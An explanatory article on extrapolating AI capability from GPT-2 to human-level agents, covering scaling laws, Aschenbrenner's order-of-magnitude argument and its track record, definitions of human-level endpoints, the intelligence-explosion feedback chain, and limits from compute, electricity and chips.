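# Extrapolating AI capability from GPT-2 to human-level agents and an intelligence explosion

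## What is being extrapolated, and to what endpoint

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best of them wrote barely coherent paragraphs in 2019 and, in 2026, complete software projects that would take a skilled engineer days. Extrapolating AI capability means measuring this growth, assuming it continues, and estimating when AI will reach a given level of ability. According to several prominent forecasts, AI will be able to do most of the cognitive work employers now pay for in only a few years. Many of the same forecasters expect AI that can do AI research to speed up AI progress, an idea the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that produces years of advances in months or less.

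### Building and testing a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The network learns the rules of grammar and programming languages without being given them, because they help it predict the text. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

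Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters like it because outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, whereas outsiders have no similar way to estimate the quality of a company's ideas.

Pre-training teaches a network to continue text, but it takes further training to make the network reliably helpful. This later stage, called post-training, includes showing the network worked examples of the behavior developers want. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Human ratings determine which answers are good in conversation, while a program can often check answers in mathematics and code, which makes it easy to repeat the training on a vast scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that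 since January 2025 a growing share of improvement has come from post-training and from letting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning uses compute every time someone runs the model, so pre-training compute is now only part of the compute behind a model's performance.

An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps. Developers wrap the model in software that lets it run commands, open web pages, read the results and try again. Where a chatbot would suggest a fix for a program, an agent edits the file, runs the tests and keeps going until they pass or its budget runs out.

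A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built one called MirrorCode with the evaluation group METR. In it, an AI agent has to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. The agent gets each program's documentation and some example tests, and can run the original as many times as needed, but has no internet access. Its version must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden tests, which on average make up about a third of the total. The tasks are demanding, but they are specified more exactly than most engineering work, where clients also change their requirements.

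### Coding from GPT-2 to the agents of 2026

Programming is a good example of how far the models have come. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was trained on ordinary prose, not code, so researchers had to train it further on code from GitHub before testing it on programming problems for *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021). The best model in that comparison, the newer GPT-Neo, fully solved about 4% of the introductory problems and none of the hardest.

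GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was far larger, but it solved 0% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises that each ask for a small Python function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported this result and introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, which solved 28.8%. A Codex model with 300 million weights solved 13.2%, while a general GPT model with 12 billion weights, forty times as many, solved none. These results are hard to explain if language models improved only by getting bigger, because the gain came from further training on code.

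By 2023, models were being compared with people. *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did better than most human programmers in contests on the practice sites LeetCode and GeeksforGeeks. *Unmasking the giant* (2023) found that GPT-4 stood out on its training set of LeetCode problems, but that humans beat it on the test set, where it scored about twice as well as GPT-3. That study took its human figure from LeetCode's published acceptance rates, not from a direct contest. These results suggest that GPT-4 was around the level of an ordinary contestant on short, self-contained puzzles, and that whether it beat humans depended on the choice of puzzles.

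Agents in 2026 work on whole programs. On the MirrorCode benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best models of a year earlier scored roughly 30% and succeeded only on easier targets such as a calendar tool, according to the benchmark's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Opus 4.7 scored 56%, but every model still failed the most complex tasks, as The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports.

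Memorization may explain some of this, since the target programs are open source and the models have probably seen the originals. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on others that did. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a larger job, in which AI translated Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

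Coding is also a favorable case for AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. AI progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way, but a forecaster who applies the coding trend to law or management assumes that it has.

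### Why the charts are logarithmic

METR summarizes progress with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Wikipedia lists METR's estimate for GPT-2 as two seconds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, which is nearly 50,000 times as long. On a linear chart that runs to 27 hours, GPT-2's horizon and GPT-4's horizon of four or five minutes would both be close to zero.

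A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same height, so a quantity that multiplies by the same amount each year traces a straight line. Extending that line means assuming that the growth rate will hold. Forecasters call a factor of ten an order of magnitude, or OOM, so two OOMs are a factor of 100.

The scale also turns multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to combine different sources of growth. Genewein and colleagues work with three. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three. Multiplied together:

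1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

In OOMs, the same sum is 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.48, or a little over one. Genewein and colleagues round this down to a factor of ten a year. Ten years at that rate would be a factor of ten billion. This result is sensitive to the yearly rate, because any error in the rate compounds ten times.

Equal distances on such charts don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid progress on the chart can mean that models are in a range where longer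 tasks are barely harder.

### Five endpoints

"Human-level AI" sounds like one destination. Forecasters use the phrase, or something close to it, for at least five.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is the oldest and loosest term. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use it for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they add that the first such system will be superhuman at many of them. Others define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

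*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a **drop-in remote worker**, an AI that a company could take on much as it takes on a remote employee and assign projects to without first reorganizing its work around the AI. A model could pass every professional exam and still fall short of this standard because it loses track of a project in the second week.

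**AI that can do most paid cognitive work** is an economic endpoint. The forum essay *Career decisions if you take AGI seriously* sets the threshold at systems able to perform the large majority of economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Systems can have this ability years before employers use it, so a forecast of when AI will reach this endpoint is not a forecast of when employers will adopt it.

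**A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** is much narrower. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). An AI could meet this standard and still be of little use in other fields, such as architecture.

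**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is the most demanding of the five. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* describes it as AI that strictly dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI might be able to run a research laboratory and still fall short because of one persistent weakness, such as in reading technical drawings.

Forecasts for these endpoints differ even when the same people make them. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development, but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

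"AI automates AI research" could describe any of three endpoints, which Ajeya Cotra distinguishes in Planned Obsolescence by asking what would happen if an AI company lost all its human researchers overnight. Today, Cotra thinks, the remaining agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. At "adequacy", the agents could make some headway on their own, however clumsily. At "parity", losing the humans would slow the company less than losing the AIs. At "supremacy", the company would move faster without people, much as a chess computer gains nothing from a human partner. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Cotra notes that when the expected wait is only a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple it.

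SAR is close to parity on this ladder because it compares AI alone with humans alone, though the humans are the best in the world, not just the company's own staff. A company could therefore reach SAR while its staff, working alongside the AI, still contributed a good deal. The point at which people no longer contribute, which the term "superhuman researcher" may suggest, is a later milestone.

A forecast date is meaningful only if the forecaster names the endpoint, and the right endpoint depends on the claim. For a claim about jobs, the forecaster has to specify a share of paid cognitive work and say whether AI could do that work or actually does it. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant endpoint is the automation of AI research, at SAR or some other stated degree, because the feedback would start there. Reaching AGI in the median-human sense would not establish that either endpoint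 had been reached, because the median human is not an AI researcher and specialists do much of the paid work.

### The chain from chips to an intelligence explosion

Between the growth of the past few years and any of these endpoints lies a chain of five steps:

1. **Inputs grow.** Companies buy more and better chips and put more effort into research. This step fails if money, electricity or chip production runs short.
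2. **Inputs raise effective compute.** Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a new method needs a third of the compute for the same result, effective compute triples with no new hardware. The step fails if such methods become too hard to find.
3. **Effective compute raises measured capability.** Each further OOM has to keep buying better scores, on tests that still mean something.
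4. **Measured capability becomes useful work.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions.
5. **Useful work in AI research speeds up the inputs.** AI that helps to find better algorithms raises effective compute, and the chain begins again. It fails to accelerate if each new discovery costs more effort than the extra AI labor supplies.

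A forecast can fail at any of these links, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of compute fairly tractable to forecast, since it has been steady for a decade or longer. They think it is impossible to say definitively how much capability that compute will produce. If every equal gain in capability needs ten times the effective compute of the last, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress, but if capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially as well.

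The feedback from AI into AI research is newer. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Software improvements would feed back into research faster than hardware improvements, because a company can use a better algorithm or model almost at once, while new chips require factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software.

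How much a broken link matters depends on the forecast. If test scores stop translating into useful work, benchmark scores can keep rising while workplaces change slowly. If the feedback is weak, AI may still take over most paid cognitive work without an intelligence explosion, at a pace limited by chips and human ingenuity. But AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, so Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate it before most other work. The feedback loop could then close inside a few companies while most employers were still learning how to use agents.

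## The argument from orders of magnitude

The best-known attempt to quantify this chain is "From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs", the opening chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner estimates how much effective compute grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4, compares what the two models could do, and projects when effective compute will have grown by the same factor again. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

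### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates of raw compute. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 somewhere between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, in about four years. This was faster than the usual trend. The training compute of leading models had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half, which would give only 2 OOMs in four years. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to GPT-3, for which OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment to a whole data center in one step.

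The best data on algorithmic progress came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Four years at that rate would add up to 2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner allows for as little as 1 OOM, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and because GPT-4 finished pre-training in 2022, before its release. Gains in compute and algorithms together come to 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

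He calls a further kind of progress "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Early language models had to answer hard math problems with the first words they produced, which most people couldn't do either. Letting a model write out its steps, a technique called chain of thought, improved math and reasoning more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. Raters liked a small model trained on human ratings as much as a model more than 100 times its size without that training. METR measured the combined effect of such changes on a set of agent tasks. The base GPT-4 model completed 5% of them, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and supporting software completed nearly 40%.

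The total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs does not include unhobbling. Aschenbrenner thinks unhobbling mattered about as much as the other two sources, but finds it hard to measure on the same scale.

### From GPT-4 to 2027

Extending both trends for four years gives:

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 OOMs, a 10,000-fold rise

Aschenbrenner's own range is 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, or 100,000-fold. Part of the gap between 4 and 5 arises because four years and nine months separate GPT-4's release in March 2023 from the end of 2027. The rest comes from optimism about spending. He considers 2 more OOMs of raw compute very likely and 3 plausible, and adding 2 OOMs from algorithms to the 3 makes 5. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with 5 OOMs more effective compute could train an equally capable model in about a minute.

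The trend rates alone don't quite support his conclusion. He expects another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but that jump took at least 4.5 orders of magnitude and the trend gives 4. Either spending has to grow faster than the trend or unhobbling has to make up the difference.

Aschenbrenner expected a great deal from unhobbling. Models would learn to operate a computer as a person does, and longer inputs would let a company brief a model on its documents and messages, much as it briefs a new employee. The largest gain would come from longer thinking. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a token being a word or part of one. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which at that rate is a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be months.

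That is 4 OOMs more compute spent on each answer. In experiments with the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace 1 OOM of extra training. At that ratio, 4 OOMs of thinking would equal about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that applying the Hex ratio to language models is a guess.

### What moves the date most

Suppose that algorithms improve at only half the rate:

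4 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 3 OOMs, a 1,000-fold rise

Effective compute in the final year is then ten times lower, which sounds like a disaster for the forecast. In calendar terms the damage is smaller, because at 0.75 OOM a year the missing OOM arrives 16 months later. The date depends on a simple division, the number of OOMs needed divided by the number gained each year. Counting from March 2023, it gives these arrival years for an AI that can do an AI researcher's job:

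| OOMs needed beyond GPT-4 | At 1 OOM a year | At 0.75 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 5 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 6 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 7 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10 | 2033 | 2036 |

Halving the rate of algorithmic progress delays the projected date by one to three years, while raising the requirement from 4 OOMs to 10 delays it by six to eight. The requirement also has the least evidence behind it. Researchers can estimate growth rates from past models, but nobody has yet seen an automated AI researcher. Aschenbrenner's chart places one about six OOMs above GPT-4. A writer on the website Portside asks why the figure is six rather than five, seven or ten. The same article quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who granted that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but only because "we are too ignorant to rule it out".

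Aschenbrenner partly agrees. In an addendum, he writes that he used to spread his uncertainty about AGI over many decades, but now thinks it should be spread over orders of magnitude (OOMs). Moore's law delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its best, and he expects about 10 in the 2020s. If AGI is equally likely to need any number of OOMs from one to ten, there is a 50% chance that five will be enough. This is a reasonable approach, but the answer depends on where the range ends. If it extends to 20 OOMs, the chance that five will be enough falls to 25%.

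The fast growth will also end, because a company can raise its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 billion only once, and chip designers can specialize their chips for AI only so far. Aschenbrenner expects progress through the OOMs to be several times slower after the early 2030s, so the last row of the table is too early even by his account. He concludes that if this scale-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be a long way off.

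Growth could stop sooner if the data runs out. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public archive of the web holds about 30 trillion without duplicates. Repeating the same text adds almost nothing after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner sees a "very real chance" of a stall, but bets that companies will get around the shortage with reinforcement learning and data that models generate themselves. Kannegieter (2024) replies in *AI Timelines and National Security* that insiders' confidence does not solve the problem.

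### The school-age ladder

Aschenbrenner translates OOMs into ability by comparing models to people at different stages of school. GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five, so he compares it to a preschooler. He compares GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students on the SAT and Advanced Placement exams, to a smart high-schooler. One more jump of the same size, he argues, should produce something like a PhD or an expert. He relies on these comparisons even though he calls them "difficult and flawed."

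In *AGI by 2027?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) objects to the chart that shows this. Its left axis measures effective compute and its right axis lists the school ages at even intervals, so a straight line in one is automatically a straight line in the other. Marcus says the right axis "presupposes its own conclusion". He also denies that GPT-4 was at a high-school level, because it did some things better than a smart student, some worse and very few reliably. Kannegieter makes a similar point, noting that GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter and most students couldn't. But GPT-4 might invent court cases for a legal brief, which students could be trusted not to do.

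The objection about spacing is more damaging. The ladder has only three observed levels, and Aschenbrenner named them after seeing what the models could do. The names rank the models without measuring the gaps in ability between them. The steps also weren't equal in compute, since GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 2 OOMs with hardly any help from algorithms, while GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly 2.5 to 4. Many curves would fit three points this imprecise, and some of them flatten out before reaching PhD level.

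Describing models by school age also implies that they develop as children do. A child becomes a researcher by learning from experience over many years, whereas OpenAI trained a new, larger network for each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4. So we can't infer anything about the next model from the fact that high-schoolers often go on to earn PhDs.

Aschenbrenner replies by pointing to past progress that exceeded predictions. When researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. The benchmark's creators thought it would be impractical to do well just by increasing model sizes and budgets. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best model's score as of June 2022, and machine-learning researchers expected a lower score than the forecasters did. The best model scored 50%, above the top of the forecasters' range, and by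 2024 models were scoring over 90%.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the same kind of mistake. In January 2023, after an AI model earned a D on his economics midterm, he bet that no AI would earn an A on one before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A about two months later.

Cases like these are good evidence that experts underestimated AI when they relied on their sense of what is hard, but weaker evidence for counting OOMs. The model that reached 50% on MATH produced 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, so the benchmark's creators were partly right that size alone wouldn't be enough, though they were wrong about how soon the other ideas would come. All of these successes were also on tests with a marking scheme, and there is no agreed way to mark whether an AI "can do the work of an AI researcher".

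Still, the skeptics' claims from 2024 have not held up well. Kannegieter wrote that language models can't reason, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that rebuilds a 16,000-line program without seeing its code. The ladder was a poor measure, but people who trusted it in 2024 would have been less surprised by the next two years than people who trusted that list of things models couldn't do.

### How the forecasts have done

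The easiest forecasts to check are in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*. They give the size of training clusters (groups of chips wired together to train a single model) in units of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time.

| Year (approximate) | Largest cluster, in H100 equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 100 megawatts |
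| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The 2024 row proved accurate, as Elon Musk's company xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in July of that year. A year later, Aschenbrenner's curve had reached about 300,000 chips and 300 megawatts, but the largest training jobs that outsiders could verify used 100,000 to 150,000 chips and around 150 megawatts. At his rate of growth, those jobs were between seven months and a year behind schedule.

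Since then, the plans at least have caught up. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) lists a Meta site in Louisiana planned at 7.5 gigawatts and another in the United Arab Emirates planned at 5, though only the first 200 megawatts of the Emirati site were due in 2026. Planned capacity can't settle a forecast about working clusters. Even a finished site of that size would settle it only if a company used the chips together to train one model, because companies also need chips to serve their customers.

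Aschenbrenner's forecasts about **investment and power** were more clearly right. He expected the world to invest about $150 billion in AI in 2024, $500 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $320 billion of capital spending, slightly more than his curve implied for the whole world, although not all of it was for AI. By November 2026 spending on AI infrastructure rivaled the US defense budget, according to a New Yorker profile quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026). Aschenbrenner also predicted that electricity would limit American data centers more than chips would, and that companies would turn to natural gas despite their climate pledges. Dubach reports that the wait for large gas turbines reached six years and that Meta ordered ten gas plants for its Louisiana site.

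**Revenue** grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner projected. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled in six months, to $2 billion in February 2024, and he extended that trend to $10 billion by early 2025. OpenAI reported reaching $10 billion in June 2025, a few months late, though Microsoft's AI business had passed that figure in January. He also projected that a big technology company would have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. That date was a little early even at his assumed growth rate, because going from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, which would be the fall of 2026. Dubach found Google still short of $100 billion in May 2026. The highest figure anyone cited in March 2026 was about $60 billion, so the projection was too high, but by less than a factor of two.

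The record on **raw training compute**, the first term in the sum, is mixed. The trend implied a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations by mid-2025. Public estimates put xAI's Grok 3 roughly 0.4 OOM above the trend and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 0.2 to 0.5 OOM below it, but these estimates are rough because companies rarely publish their training compute. Dubach writes that by May 2026 pre-training had slowed relative to reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to add up OOMs as Aschenbrenner did.

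Aschenbrenner's predictions about **capability** have held up better than those about compute. In 2024 the best models scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which specialists score about 80%. He expected models to master it within a generation or two, and by May 2026 the best score was 94%. His prediction that models would gain from thinking longer was confirmed within months, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. He also correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents that work on their own.

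These successes fit the trend in base models less well than they seem to. If Dubach is right that most of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, then they came largely from what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, which he left out of his total because he couldn't measure it. He was right about where AI was going, but the OOMs he counted explain only part of the progress.

Several claims are too vague to score. Nobody can say whether AI has made "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized jump" without a scale for jumps. The forecast of 5 OOMs of effective compute is almost as hard to score, because half of that total is algorithmic progress that companies keep secret. Published methods from the first years after GPT-4 are consistent with anything from 0.2 to 0.8 OOM a year. Over four years that is 0.8 to 3.2 OOMs, a range so wide that it could hardly have contradicted a forecast of 1 to 3. Even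 this range relies partly on the savings researchers claimed for new training methods, and companies adopt few of those methods for their largest models.

His political forecasts have been less accurate. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the leading AI companies' work by 2027 or 2028. Dubach reports that this had not happened by May 2026 but counts the forecast as partly right because defense contracting was expanding, including a $200 million Defense Department contract for Anthropic.

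The deadline for the central forecast, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job, is the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner has since become more confident. In a letter to his hedge fund's investors on November 24, 2026, he predicted about three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 alone, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026). The fund bets on the AI boom, so he has a financial stake in the prediction. It lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 and was still up 88.5% for the year through September, but these returns are better evidence about the price of AI stocks than about when AI will replace researchers.

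The new forecast also requires a different argument. In 2024, Aschenbrenner extrapolated straight trend lines to AI that could do an AI researcher's work, and expected AI to accelerate progress only after that. Three years of progress in one is faster than those lines predict. He attributes the difference to AI having already begun to speed up its own development.

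## How fast computing power grows and what could slow it

Raw compute accounts for at least half of the growth in Aschenbrenner's projection. Chip production, funding and electricity supply limit how fast it can grow.

### What more compute buys

During pre-training, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers measure its error, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

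Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that loss falls as a power of compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is small, which makes improvement expensive. To cut the loss by 10%, a company has to multiply its compute by

(1 / 0.9)^(1 / 0.05) = (1 / 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 8

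Reducing the loss by another 10% takes about eight times more compute again, so the two reductions together take nearly 70 times the original compute. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the original, or about a million times as much.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Their Chinchilla model beat a model four times its size, trained with about the same compute, because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text. The team also added a minimum error to the formula, since no model can predict text perfectly. Both papers are now dated because companies no longer publish such curves for their best models and use much of their compute for reinforcement learning, which neither formula describes. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over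 a limited range, but note that simple versions sometimes break down.

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we couldn't work out which tasks a model can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them, such as the end of a common phrase, have nothing to do with whether a model can debug a program. Small differences in accuracy also matter more on long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it does so 90% of the time. A smooth, slight fall in error can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and we can't predict from the loss curve when this will happen.

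### Growth since GPT-2

The largest publicly known training run is xAI's Grok 4 (2025), which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 125,000 times GPT-2's training compute, or 5 OOMs in a little over six years. Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), but the rate for running agents comes from its *Data Insights* and the rate for power from its *AI data centers*.

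| Quantity | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 5 months |
| Cost of training leading models | 3.5× | 0.54 | 7 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× | 0.17 | 21 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 0.66 | 5 months |
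| Power capacity of the largest data center, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 0.36 | 10 months |

The first three rows are consistent, since multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. Measured in OOMs, about three-quarters of the growth came from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

Growth in chip sales has slowed. The total computing power of chips sold rose about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

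Capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold in the same year. Newer chips account for most of the difference. This growth matters more than it would have in 2020 because models now use a lot of compute to reason before they answer, and a company that wants AI to do its research has to run many copies at once.

The training row is the least certain for 2026. *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard built on Epoch AI's data, puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the total for the earlier GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Companies have also learned to get more capability from less compute. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took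 fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The leading companies' total compute has kept growing quickly, but less of it may be going into any single training run.

### Electricity

As of November 2026, the AI data center with the largest power capacity is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists its capacity as about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The site has overtaken xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 946 megawatts of power capacity but still has the most computing capacity.

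The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by then. A site not yet started is unlikely to reach that size in time, since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Aschenbrenner projects that the largest cluster will reach 10 gigawatts in 2028, about four times Fairwater's planned size, so a company could match his projection only by linking several sites.

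In the United States, the main difficulty is getting connected to the grid. Before a new plant or data center can connect, grid operators have to study how it will change the flow of power. Works in Progress reports that the median wait to connect a power plant has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months now. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes electricity as the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, but Epoch AI's researchers think people overrate the problem.

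The costs support Epoch AI's view. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion to build. At an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost less than $0.9 billion. A company that has already spent tens of billions on chips can afford to pay several times the normal price for power if that gets the chips running a year sooner.

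Companies can get around the queue by building their own gas plants, though turbines are scarce too. The existing US grid could also take on nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand if large users cut their consumption by 0.5% a year, for a few hours at a time, according to Duke University researchers cited by Mother Jones (2025). That is more than three times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts at about 30 gigawatts. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* recommends faster permits and connections, but these depend on policymakers acting quickly.

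A company can also split one training run across many sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Difficulty getting electricity already delays individual sites, but it probably won't stop training runs from growing before 2030.

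### Chips

An AI chip has a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of very fast memory beside it. According to Epoch AI, the supply of memory and of the packaging that joins the parts limited production in 2025, while the supply of logic dies did not. This limit still applies, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for capacity.

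Chip factories can't expand output quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a major plant upgrade takes about two years, so much of the supply for 2028 depends on decisions made in 2026. Chips from companies other than Nvidia add to the supply. Broadcom ships the TPU, a chip designed with Google, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because each chip was more powerful. But rival chips also need advanced memory and packaging.

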